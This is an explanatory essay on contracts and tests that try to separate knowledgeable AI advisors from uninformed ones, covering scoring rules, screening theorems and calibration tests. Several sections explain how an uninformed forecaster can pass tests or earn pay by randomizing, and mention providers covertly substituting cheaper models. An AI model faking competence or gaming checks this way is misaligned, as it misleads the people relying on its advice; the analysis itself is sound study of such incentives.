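# Contracts for AI advisors of unknown competence: how to delegate so that only informed advice pays

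## The parties, the contract and the meaning of expertise

A contract for expert advice is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes an advisor's earnings depend on what the advisor reported and what then happened. In the mid-twentieth century, meteorologists wanted such rules to keep weather forecasters honest, and economists later asked whether similar rules could separate real experts from impostors. Buyers of advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same problem, because an AI model will give a fluent answer to almost anything and the buyer often cannot tell from the answer whether it is based on knowledge. The question for contract theory is whether the buyer can set payments, entry fees, penalties and limits on authority so that claiming expertise is profitable only for an advisor that has it.

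### A funder, an advisor and a trial

Suppose a research funder is about to pay for a clinical trial of a new drug. It asks an AI advisor how likely the trial is to succeed, meaning to meet its stated main objective. The advisor answers with a probability, say 0.8. Once the results are published, everyone can see whether the trial succeeded. We assume for now that the trial runs whatever the advisor answers, so there is always a result to compare with the answer.

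Even without advice, the funder can estimate a trial's chance of success from past results. *DeepImagine* (2026), a paper on predicting trial results with language models, counted 14,451 recent Phase II and Phase III drug trials (the middle and late stages of testing) and found that 50.45% missed their primary objectives. Anyone can look up that figure and answer "about 0.5". The funder wants to pay for better forecasts than that, but it is hard to tell from outside which advisors can make them.

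*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) uses 7,207 registered trials to test whether systems that predict trial results make use of information about the drug. The systems had to predict the difference between the treated group's result and the comparison group's. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the trial registry removed 21% of the squared error of a trivial guess, which looks like modest skill. But a second copy, trained without any field that identified the treatment, did better; including those fields raised the error by about 12%. A frontier language model, Claude Sonnet 5, removed 57% of the trivial guess's error, and the drug information cut its error by 20% compared with a version that didn't receive it. On accuracy alone, both systems would have passed as predictors of treatment effects.

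A language model may also have read the published result. *CT Open* (2026), a public forecasting platform, guards against this by using only trials that had no public results when each challenge window opened. A funder could learn a good deal about an advisor from a long record on such a platform. A funder with a single trial and an unfamiliar advisor has no such record and must rely on the terms it offers.

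Economists call the funder the principal. It wants the advice, offers the terms and bears the consequences. The advisor accepts or refuses the terms and, if it accepts, makes a report. An informed advisor knows something relevant to the decision that the principal does not. An uninformed advisor claims expertise but knows nothing more than the principal does, following the definition in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011). For a yes-or-no outcome, the contract sets two payments to the advisor for each possible report, one if the trial succeeds and one if it fails. Either can be negative, in which case the advisor pays. An advisor that refuses earns zero, so it accepts when it expects to earn at least zero under the contract.

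A screening contract is one that informed advisors accept and uninformed advisors refuse. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, require the informed advisor to accept the contract whatever probability it knows, even if it knows only that the odds are even. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, say that a contract screens if the uninformed advisor would refuse it under at least one belief the advisor might hold, and strongly screens if the advisor would refuse it under all of them.

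These papers also disagree about what an expert is. For Olszewski and Sandroni, an informed advisor already knows the true probability, or very nearly. Whitmeyer and Zhang define expertise as the ability to find out. They point out that two advisors may give a trial the same probability of success today, while only one of them could design and interpret a pilot study that would settle which account of the drug is right. Babaioff and colleagues add that the principal should try to attract only experts whose knowledge is valuable to its decision. An advisor who is certain that the chance is exactly 0.5 has real knowledge, but the funder could have guessed that number. Whether a screening contract exists depends largely on which of these definitions is used.

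### Hidden competence and hidden effort

So far, the funder's problem has been that it does not know what kind of advisor it faces, and its terms may attract the wrong one. Economists call this adverse selection. A different problem, moral hazard, arises when the funder knows the advisor is capable but cannot see whether it tries. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The agent picks an action at a private cost, and the principal sees only an outcome that the action made more or less likely. The payments have to make the better action worth its cost to the agent.

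With AI services, the hidden action is often substitution, in which a company sells access to its best model but secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) cite a public leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50%. Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run. Since a task fails with probability 0.39 under Opus and 0.50 under Sonnet, a single failure is very weak evidence of substitution. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) cites an audit study that found substitution hard to detect from the responses alone.

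Hidden effort and hidden incompetence call for different contract terms. A payment addresses hidden effort if it makes trying worthwhile for an advisor that has already signed. To address hidden incompetence, the payment must ensure that an advisor expects to lose money by signing if no amount of effort would help it. Most of what follows concerns incompetence, but effort also matters whenever an advisor must spend resources to become informed.

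### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose the advisor knows something and the funder only wants its true opinion. A flat fee gives the advisor no reason to be careful. Paying an amount equal to the probability the advisor gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. An advisor that believes success has probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it reports 0.8, and 0.8 if it reports that success is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this "linear score" for that reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

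A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. It is strictly proper if every other report gives less. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 so that a dishonest forecaster could not play the system. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, write it as

B(f, s) = 2f(s) − Σf² − 1,

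where f is the reported set of probabilities, f(s) is the probability it gave to the outcome s that occurred, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. For a trial with reported success probability p, the score comes to −2(1 − p)² after a success and −2p² after a failure. It runs from 0, for certainty that proves right, down to −2, for certainty that proves wrong. Readers will meet other versions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use (p − y)², with y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. That version makes lower scores better and halves all the numbers.

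The rule is proper for a reason that takes two lines to show. Let f be the truth and g the report. The expected score is

2Σf(s)g(s) − Σg(s)² − 1 = ‖f‖² − ‖f − g‖² − 1,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of squares. The advisor controls only g. It does best by making the middle term vanish, and any other report costs it exactly ‖f − g‖² on average.

Suppose the advisor believes the probability is 0.8. If it reports 0.8, it scores −0.08 with probability 0.8 and −1.28 with probability 0.2, an average of −0.32. If it hedges by reporting 0.5, it scores −0.5 either way. The difference is 0.18, which is 0.3² + 0.3². At $10,000 a point, hedging costs the advisor $1,800 on average. Exaggerating to certainty would lower its average score by 0.08, which would cost it $800.

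This argument assumes that the advisor cares only about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers agents that dislike risk, for which the honest report may no longer be the best one. Suppose the funder pays 2 plus the Brier score and the advisor values money by its logarithm, a standard model of risk aversion. If the advisor believes the probability is 0.8, it does best to report about 0.7, because the lower number narrows the gap between its two possible payments. The argument also assumes that the advisor already has a belief to report. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) objects that this is often unreasonable, because a medical expert who could pay for a more precise prediction will not do so if the increase in score is worth less than the expense.

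### Who accepts

No advisor would accept the bare Brier score as payment, because it is never positive, so the funder has to add a fixed fee. Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding an amount that does not depend on the report leaves the incentive for honesty unchanged, since the amount cancels out when the advisor compares one report with another. The fee does affect whether the advisor accepts the contract, because a proper scoring rule only makes honest reporting the best choice for an advisor who has already accepted.

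| Fixed fee added to the Brier score | Expected by an advisor that knows the chance is 0.8 | Received for reporting 0.5 | Most the advisor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.50 | 0 |

With a fee of 2, an uninformed advisor can repeat the base rate and collect 1.5 points, or $15,000, for something the funder already knew. With a fee of 0.4, reporting 0.5 loses 0.10 points, which deters the uninformed advisor but also deters one that has studied the drug and knows the chance really is 0.5. The fee must be at least 0.5 to attract every informed advisor, and at that level an uninformed one can report 0.5 without losing money. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that this problem extends well beyond the Brier score. *At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) pursues a smaller goal, which is to find terms under which informed experts report honestly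 and uninformed ones repeat the view the principal started with. The funder may then pay for advice that adds nothing, but no advisor will mislead it.

Whether an uninformed advisor refuses also depends on how it treats odds it does not know. It may hold a prior, a single probability it would bet on before seeing any special evidence, and use that to work out its expected payment. With a fee of 0.4, an advisor whose prior lies between about 0.28 and 0.72 refuses. Outside that range it accepts, even if it has no good reason for its prior. For example, an advisor with an unfounded prior of 0.8 expects to gain 0.08, so it accepts and gives the funder a bad probability. If the true chance is 0.5, the advisor will lose 0.28 on average. This is a concern with AI models, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as prone to overconfidence even when they are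 wrong.

The other possibility is worst-case evaluation. The advisor has no prior, only a range of probabilities it thinks possible, and it judges each course of action by the lowest expected payment in that range. If it cannot rule anything out, reporting 0.8 could bring an average score of −1.28, because the drug may have no chance of working. Reporting 0.5 brings −0.5 whatever the probability, so the advisor reports 0.5 and accepts the contract only if the fee is at least 0.5. Olszewski and Sandroni assume an advisor this cautious because it should be the easiest to deter, which makes their negative result stronger.

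Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the most an uninformed advisor can guarantee itself by randomizing its report equals the contract's lowest value across all priors. In the example, with a fee of 0.4, both equal −0.10, and the lowest value occurs at a prior of 0.5. A contract that deters the worst-case advisor therefore also deters some advisor with a prior, though possibly only one that thinks the odds are close to even.

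An advisor with partial knowledge falls between the informed and the uninformed. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) considers a forecaster who can say only that the chance of rain lies between 50% and 70%. Ordinary scoring rules are designed for a forecaster with one precise belief. Under the Brier score, this forecaster would report 0.5 if it judged by the worst case and 0.6 if it averaged the ends of its range, and neither report would convey the range itself.

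The last column of the table shows a further constraint, limited liability, which caps how much the advisor can lose. Dütting and colleagues use its strictest form, in which payments are never negative. Olszewski and Sandroni require only that transfers stay within some bound. Under the strict form, the Brier contract needs a fee of 2, and the uninformed advisor gets 1.5 points without risk.

### Whom the terms act on, and what they set

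"The AI advisor" can mean three parties. One is the company that supplies the model. It can accept or refuse a contract and pay a penalty up to some limit, so the economic theory fits it with little adjustment. A supplier contract must also govern the company's hidden choices about which model to run.

Another possible advisor is a model in training, whose payment is the reward, a number that the training procedure uses to make some outputs more likely than others. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports that such training improved an open model's Brier score from 0.1994 to 0.1453, on the scale where lower is better and a constant answer of 0.5 scores 0.25. The typical gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies shrank from about 0.13 to 0.04. However, a model in training cannot turn down the contract. It can only abstain, and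 only if its developers allow "I don't know" as an answer and give that answer its own reward.

The third is a deployed model that reads the terms in its instructions. It receives no money and its training is over, so experiments are needed to tell whether a stated penalty changes its answers. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which language models responded to contracts and to whether others could observe them. In one, models acting as principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and behaved more as game theory predicts when they deliberated longer. This is some reason to expect written terms to matter, but only a weak reason to assume that a model will weigh expected payments as the theorems require.

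The principal controls three things: payment, conditions of entry and scope of authority. Payment is what the advisor gains or loses for each report and outcome. Conditions of entry are what the advisor must do or put at risk before its report counts, such as paying a fee. Scope of authority is what the principal lets follow from the advice. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task, and argue for stricter limits where the effects are hard to undo. The funder might treat the advisor's 0.8 as one opinion beside those of its human reviewers, or it might use the number alone to decide which trials get money. In the second case, the advisor could stop a trial by predicting its failure, and there would be no result against which to score the prediction.

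## Why a payment rule alone can fail to keep out an uninformed advisor

Under the Brier contract, an uninformed advisor can safely report 0.5, which earns the same whatever happens. It does not help for the funder to switch to a contract in which every report loses money under one outcome or the other. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if an informed advisor accepts a contract whatever it knows the probability to be, then even an uninformed advisor that judges contracts by their worst case accepts it too.

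### What the theorem assumes

In their model, an informed advisor has a signal p and knows the true probability of success lies very close to it. It accepts the contract if, for every p it might have learned, an honest report is worth at least as much on average as refusing, even if the true probability is slightly less favorable than p. An uninformed advisor accepts if it has some way of choosing a report, possibly at random, that, whether the trial succeeds or fails, is worth at least as much on average as refusing.

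Most of the assumptions make the funder's task easier. The informed advisor always tells the truth, so the contract needn't reward honesty. The funder is willing to spend large amounts, and the uninformed advisor judges a contract by its worst case. A further, technical assumption is that any payment the advisor has to make costs it at least some fixed minimum, such as the value of the time the payment takes. Since an informed advisor must tolerate a small error in its signal, this minimum guarantees that its expected gain from accepting is at least some positive amount, δ, at every p.

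### A contract with no safe report

In Olszewski and Sandroni's example, δ is 0.1. For a report p of 0.5 or more, the contract pays (1 − p)² + 1.1 after a success and p² − 1.4 after a failure. For a report below 0.5, it pays (1 − p)² − 1.4 after a success and p² + 1.1 after a failure.

| Report | Payment if the trial succeeds | Payment if the trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.76 | 1.14 |
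| 0.5 | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss | 0.35 on average | 0.35 on average |

An advisor that knows the chance is 0.8 and reports it expects 0.8 × 1.14 − 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.76. An informed advisor expects the least when it knows the chance is exactly 0.5, but that is still 0.10, so every informed advisor accepts.

Every report can lose the advisor at least 0.4. Announcing 1 loses money on average if the true probability is below about 0.27, and announcing 0 loses money on average if the probability is above about 0.73. An uninformed advisor that cannot rule out either case would refuse the contract if it had to settle on a single report.

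An uninformed advisor can toss a coin and report a probability of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. If the trial succeeds, it receives 1.10 points half the time and −0.40 half the time, an average of 0.35. If the trial fails, the two payments swap and the average is the same. At $10,000 a point, the advisor expects $3,500 even though it knows nothing. No other way of randomizing guarantees more, because when the true probability is 0.5, no report earns more than 0.35 on average.

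The advisor knows the odds of its own coin even though it does not know the odds that the drug works. If the coin decides what it announces, its chance of losing $4,000 is one half whatever the drug does. In Olszewski and Sandroni's terms, randomizing adds risk without adding uncertainty. Once the coin lands, this protection ends. An advisor that has drawn heads and must announce 1 faces unknown odds again, and it would want to withdraw if it still judged by the worst case. The argument therefore assumes that the advisor evaluates the whole plan in advance and then carries it out.

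The example is flawed as a practical contract because it adds the squared terms instead of subtracting them, so the honest report has a lower expected payment than any other report on the same side of 0.5. An advisor that knows the chance is 0.8 expects 0.76 from reporting it honestly and 0.85 from reporting 0.5. Olszewski and Sandroni can ignore this because they assume honesty, but a funder could not. An easy repair is to pay 1.6 − (1 − p)² after a success and −0.9 − p² after a failure for reports of 0.5 or more, and to swap the constants 1.6 and −0.9 for lower reports. Honesty then has the highest expected payment, every report can still lose money, and every informed advisor still expects at least 0.1. An uninformed advisor that tosses a coin between 0.50 and 0.49 expects at least 0.09 under either outcome, so it accepts the repaired contract too.

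### The proof

The general proof treats the advisor's choice as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature picks the true probability of success, p′. The advisor picks a report or a lottery over reports. The advisor's payoff is the contract's expected value to it, which Nature tries to minimize.

1. Suppose the advisor could see p′ before reporting. It could announce p′ and would then be in the same position as an informed advisor that knows p′. By assumption, this is worth at least δ more than refusing.
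2. So for every choice Nature can make, the advisor has a reply that gains at least δ.
3. By the minimax theorem, the advisor loses essentially nothing by moving first, provided it can randomize. There is therefore one lottery over reports that gains at least δ/2 against every p′.
4. In particular, this lottery gains at least δ/2 when p′ is 1 and when p′ is 0. It beats refusing whether the trial succeeds or fails, so the uninformed advisor accepts.

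Step 3 goes from "for every choice by Nature there is a good reply" to "there is one reply that is good against every choice". Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, points out that this is normally a fallacy, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. The inference is valid in finite games if the players can randomize. Olszewski and Sandroni use Ky Fan's extension of this result because their advisor has infinitely many reports to choose from. Randomizing matters because, as in the example above, there may be no single report that is profitable against every p′ even though each p′ has a profitable report.

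### Longer records

Olszewski and Sandroni extend the theorem to an endless series of trials, which gives the funder more evidence than a single result. Before the first trial, the advisor hands over a complete probability model, which gives the chance of success in each trial after every possible run of earlier results. The contract can then pay or charge the advisor after each trial, depending on the model and all the results so far. If informed advisors gain by accepting such a contract, uninformed ones still do too.

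This version needs two further conditions. The contract must cap the payments for each model the advisor might submit, and the advisor must discount the future, valuing later money less. Together, these conditions ensure that two series of results that agree for long enough lead to nearly the same total payoff, and the minimax argument depends on that continuity. The cap is hardly a restriction in practice, since any real advisor has limited liability.

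In practice, a funder with many trials would probably use a simpler contract, based on a statistical test with a pass mark. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, describe a contract of this kind in which the advisor receives a reward for submitting its model and pays a penalty if the model later fails the test. Suppose the reward is $10,000, the penalty is $100,000, and the test fails a correct model at most 5% of the time. An informed advisor expects to keep at least $5,000. If an uninformed advisor had a 95% chance of failing, it would expect to lose $85,000 and would stay away. The contract works only if an uninformed advisor cannot find a way to pass the test.

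### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The most familiar test of probability forecasts is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it used. An advisor can easily be calibrated on drug trials with very little knowledge. If it had answered 0.5 for every trial counted in *DeepImagine*, it would have been off by less than half a percentage point.

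That advisor at least knew the base rate. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. Their randomized method becomes calibrated in the long run on any series of outcomes, including one produced by an opponent who sees all the past forecasts. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true, and it came out seven years after the technical report.

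Hart's own proof again uses the game against Nature, with a "rainmaker" who controls the weather in Nature's place. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, it could announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values, and the law of large numbers would make those forecasts nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized method does as well against every plan. Hart shows that N³ periods are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N, so 1,000 periods are enough for an error of 0.1 and 8,000 for an error of 0.05.

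The forecaster has to randomize here too, because an opponent that could predict each forecast could make every one wrong by at least 0.5. It would produce a success whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and a failure otherwise.

The funder also learns little from calibration about how much a forecaster knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes a place where each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. In the paper's ten-day illustration, a forecaster that blurs these numbers to 60% and 40% also passes the calibration test, while one that exaggerates them to 100% and 0% fails. An informed expert can therefore hold back much of what it knows and still pass the test.

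The funder might add stricter checks, such as whether the forecasts were right on average in trials that followed two failures. Each check of this kind selects trials by the outcomes so far and the forecasts made. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews a result that a forecaster with no knowledge can eventually satisfy every such check on any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the checks that a computer program could perform fit on a list like this.

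### Tests that use only what happened

Some tests are so weak that an uninformed advisor can pass them without randomizing its forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider one that compares the average forecast with the overall success rate. The advisor keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the number of successes. It announces 0.5 when the total is zero, 1 when it is negative and 0 when it is positive. After the first trial the total is always either 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 trials the average forecast is within 0.005 of the success rate. The advisor passes even though every forecast after the first is 0 or 1 and none contains any information about the next outcome.

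A better test would catch this advisor, but for many kinds of test, some uninformed advisor can pass. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and passes a forecaster that knows the true probabilities with probability 1 − ε, an uninformed forecaster can pass it with the same probability on every possible series of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit in 2008. Their theorem covers any test that can fail an advisor at any date, as long as it uses only the results so far and the forecasts the advisor actually made. They also restate the theorem for reward-and-penalty contracts. If the informed advisor accepts such a contract, so does the uninformed one, however large the penalty, however small the reward and however much data the funder collects.

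A proper scoring rule rewards knowledge as well as calibration, but Foster and Vohra explain that it doesn't provide a pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the outcomes are, which the tester doesn't know. On the Brier scale used here, an advisor that knows every trial has a 0.8 chance of success averages −0.32. One that knows every trial is an even bet averages −0.5, the same as an advisor that always says 0.5. A pass mark of −0.4 would therefore fail a real expert whenever the trials were even bets.

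Keeping the test secret helps only a little. The funder could draw its test at random from a set, but an advisor that knows the odds of the draw can treat the procedure as one test and pass it. However, Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy passes all tests of this kind, so an advisor that cannot guess how the funder will choose is in a weaker position.

The theorem may not apply to a test that also examines what the advisor's model would have predicted after results that never occurred. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in 2009, and it makes a screening contract possible with an advisor that judges by the worst case. This does not contradict their 2007 result for complete models, because the advisor in the 2009 paper does not discount the future, so a penalty in the very distant future still deters it. They are cautious about using the test, and they note a limit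 on every test that rarely rejects a correct model. If an uninformed advisor can draw up a finite list of possible models, it can choose a report that will probably pass if any model on the list is correct.

### Which assumption carries the result

It is odd to assume that an advisor cares only about the worst case and randomizes to protect itself. Olszewski and Sandroni wrote in 2008 that this assumption was not meant to be realistic, and that their result would also hold for less cautious advisors.

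Whitmeyer and Zhang confirm this for an uninformed advisor that has a prior. If no advisor can gather further evidence, an uninformed advisor with any prior will also accept a contract that every informed advisor accepts. The proof needs neither randomization nor a minimax theorem. Suppose the uninformed advisor's prior implies a 0.6 chance of success. An informed advisor that knows the chance is 0.6 accepts the contract, and the uninformed one can make the same report and expect the same payment.

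The two kinds of uninformed advisor differ in what they actually earn. One that relies on an unfounded prior expects to make money but may not, and it may go broke if it keeps signing such contracts. The coin-tosser earns 0.35 on average, whatever the drug's chances are. A funder can therefore count on losses to eventually drive out only those incompetent advisors that believe their own forecasts.

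The advisor's pessimism matters more for contracts that do screen out uninformed advisors. The 2009 test deters an uninformed advisor because the advisor focuses on the results under which it would fail. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that a less pessimistic advisor may accept the contract.

The theorem depends on the assumption that informed advisors accept the contract at every possible probability. Step 1 of the proof uses this assumption, because an uninformed advisor can profit by copying Nature's choice only if an informed advisor who knew that choice would profit. The Brier contract with a fee of 0.4 deters the worst-case advisor only because it also turns away informed advisors when the chance they know is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If the funder knew that no drug's chance fell in that range, the contract would turn away no informed advisors. Olszewski and Sandroni note that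 their theorem on tests does not extend to cases where probabilities near 0.5 are impossible, though it still holds if the probabilities are confined to a single interval.

They defend the assumption on two grounds. A tester should not reject a claim without testing it, and people value knowing the odds, even if they are 50-50, because they can then stop looking for patterns. Their example is the claim that asset prices follow a random walk, which economists have tested at length. The defense is stronger for a scientist than for a funder, who gains little when an expert confirms the probability the funder had already assumed. But a contract that excludes probabilities in the middle of the range appeals only to advisors with strong opinions, and some of those opinions will be unfounded.

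*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) still treats it as established that a single expert cannot be tested, except when the tester relaxes its requirements, restricts the possible processes or can compare two experts.

### How hard the deception is to compute

The minimax theorem shows that a deceiving strategy exists, but not how to find it. With one trial, the strategy can be as simple as a coin toss, but with long records and complicated tests, computing it might be beyond any real advisor.

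Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test that an uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing only if its forecasts could be used to factor large numbers. The test reads the results as a string of ones and zeros, which may happen to spell out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 15, 5, 3. It fails the forecaster only if the string spells out a correct factorization and the forecaster, once the number had appeared, gave the factors a probability below ε. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails at most a fraction ε of the time, because it fails only when something with a true probability below ε happens. To pass on every string, an uninformed forecaster must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number with about 1/ε random draws from its forecasts. Fortnow and Vohra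 thought it unlikely that an efficient way to factor large numbers exists, since many commercial encryption schemes assume that it doesn't. The test is quick to run, and a variant requires an uninformed forecaster to solve still harder problems. Fortnow and Vohra concluded that Sandroni's theorem has little bearing on practical forecasting algorithms.

In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) construct a test that a computer can run but that no strategy a computer can run will reliably pass without knowledge. To beat every test of this kind, a deceiver would need to solve the halting problem, that is, determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can do. Hu and Shmaya also point out that fast algorithms can pass calibration tests without any knowledge. Computational difficulty therefore does not protect a funder that relies on calibration tests.

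These specially built tests guarantee only that an uninformed forecaster will fail on some process. Such a forecaster would fail Fortnow and Vohra's test if the results encoded factorizations, but there is no reason to expect drug trial results to do that. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, studied processes that are themselves limited to efficient computation, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the record. Under their most basic definition, an efficient forecaster with no knowledge can then pass, with high probability, every efficient test that an informed forecaster would pass.

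## Checking whether a separating contract exists for a single advisor

The 2007 theorem applies when the funder wants every informed advisor to accept, whatever probability it knows, and when being informed means already knowing that probability. A designer can check both conditions before writing any terms. A contract can separate informed from uninformed advisors if either of two conditions holds, though it will not screen out every uninformed advisor. The first is that there are probabilities no informed advisor would ever hold, and the average, which is all an uninformed advisor has to go on, is one of them. The second is that an expert can learn more after signing than it knew before.

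### Ruling out the average

Suppose the funder knows that a drug's chance of success is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. An informed advisor knows which it is, while an uninformed advisor knows only what the funder knows and so puts the chance at 1/2. Under the contract, the advisor names the outcome it thinks less likely, receives 0.35 points, and loses 1 point if that outcome occurs.

An informed advisor names success when the chance of success is 1/4 and failure when it is 3/4. Either way, the named outcome happens one time in four, so the advisor pays the penalty that often and expects 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. Whatever an uninformed advisor names will happen half the time, so it expects 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, and tossing a coin to choose doesn't help. At $10,000 a point, the informed advisor gains $1,000 on average and the uninformed one loses $1,500. Any payment from 0.25 up to just under 0.5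 would also separate them.

Now suppose the chance might also be exactly 1/2, and an advisor might know this. To attract that advisor, the funder has to raise the payment to 0.5.

| What the advisor knows | Expects with a payment of 0.35 | Expects with a payment of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 1/4, or it is 3/4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The chance is exactly 1/2 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Only that the average is 1/2 | −0.15 | 0 |

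The last two rows would match under any contract, since both advisors put the chance at 1/2 and can make the same reports.

Babaioff and colleagues study restrictions of this kind by supposing that the informed advisor's probability comes from some set P. They give conditions on P, related to its convexity, under which screening is possible. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's account, the condition is that the average probability under the prior lies outside P. A set of probabilities is convex if it contains everything between any two of its members, as the range from 0.2 to 0.7 does. The average of values drawn from a convex set is always in the set, so the uninformed advisor can always imitate some possible informed advisor. The pair 1/4 and 3/4 is not convex, and the average lies between the two values, outside the set.

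When the average a lies outside P, the funder can base a suitable contract on the Brier score. The funder pays the advisor its Brier score, minus the score that reporting a would have earned, minus a small charge ε. An advisor that knows the chance is p then expects 2(p − a)² − ε from an honest report. An uninformed advisor can do no better than report a and lose ε. The contract works if ε is positive but smaller than 2(p − a)² for every p in P. In the example, 2(p − a)² is 0.125, so a charge of 0.06 leaves the informed advisor with 0.065 and costs the uninformed one 0.06. Barreras and Riascos describe Babaioff and colleagues' method as using scoring rules under non-convexity assumptions. Unlike naming the less likely outcome, a scoring rule gives the funder an honest probability.

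The upper limit on ε falls quickly as P approaches the average. If the two possible chances were 0.45 and 0.55, ε would have to be below 0.005 points, or $50.

The funder also needs to know the average. If the chance were 1/4 nine times in ten and 3/4 otherwise, the average would be 0.3. An uninformed advisor could then name success every time and expect 0.05 from the contract that pays 0.35. To deter it, the funder would have to lower the payment to between 0.25 and 0.3. An uninformed advisor that judges by the worst case is easier to deter, because it ignores that 1/4 is more common. The best it can guarantee itself is still the coin-tosser's −0.15.

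### Which experts are worth attracting

Babaioff and colleagues conclude that knowing a hidden probability does not by itself make someone a valuable expert. Suppose the funder must decide, before the trial reports, whether to reserve factory capacity for the drug. The reservation costs 0.5 points and is worth 1 point if the trial succeeds. Without advice, the funder expects to gain zero whether or not it reserves. With an informed advisor, it reserves only when the chance of success is 3/4, which gains it 0.25 half the time, or 0.125 on average. That just covers the 0.10 the informed advisor expects to earn. An advisor that truthfully reports 1/2 leaves the funder's expected gain at zero, and the presence of such an advisor also makes screening impossible.

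Their claim holds in only one direction. If the condition on P fails, an expert is not guaranteed to be valuable, but even if it holds, the advice may still be useless for a particular decision. For example, if the reservation cost 0.8 points, the funder would turn it down at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and would be paying a genuine expert for advice that could not change the decision.

A funder of drug trials may find that an informed advisor's possible forecasts leave a gap around the uninformed one. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for (80% power), and accept about a 5% chance of a positive result if the drug does nothing. An advisor that knew whether the drug had the hoped-for effect would therefore put the probability of a positive result at 0.8 or 0.05. It would expect to earn 0.15 or 0.30, respectively, from the contract that pays 0.35, while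 an uninformed advisor relying on a base rate of 1/2 would still expect to lose 0.15.

However, a drug with about 70% of the hoped-for effect gives the same trial roughly even odds, and an advisor that knew this would refuse the contract. An advisor with real but weak evidence would also refuse. In the original example, an advisor that is 60% sure the chance is 3/4 puts it at 0.55 overall and expects to lose 0.10. The condition applies to the probabilities that informed advisors might hold, and even when there is a gap between the true chances, partial evidence tends to lead advisors to probabilities inside it.

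The funder could do without these advisors, since their advice is worth little. At 0.55, reserving the factory gains only 0.05. The contract then selects advisors whose knowledge exceeds a threshold, which is similar to what Babaioff and colleagues propose. However, the funder can no longer read a refusal as a sign of ignorance.

### Signing before looking

So far, the advisor has known the probability when deciding whether to sign. The funder could instead reveal the details of the trial only after the advisor has signed.

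*An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) shows with an example how much assuming a prior matters. An advisor reports the chance of rain. It passes if it reported at least 1/2 and it rains, or reported less and it stays dry. If the true chance is 1/2, a real expert passes only half the time, and so does a fake that picks its report at random. The test is therefore worthless if judged by this worst case. But if every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the real expert passes 3/4 of the time on average, while the fake still passes half the time. Silva concludes that the testing literature is pessimistic largely because it does not assume a prior.

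In this setting, the contract with a payment of 0.35 and a penalty of 1 gives the same figures as before. An expert that signs before learning the probability expects to pay the penalty a quarter of the time and to gain 0.10, while the fake expects to lose 0.15. Every probability is possible, including 1/2, but the 2007 theorem doesn't apply because the expert now needs to profit only on average.

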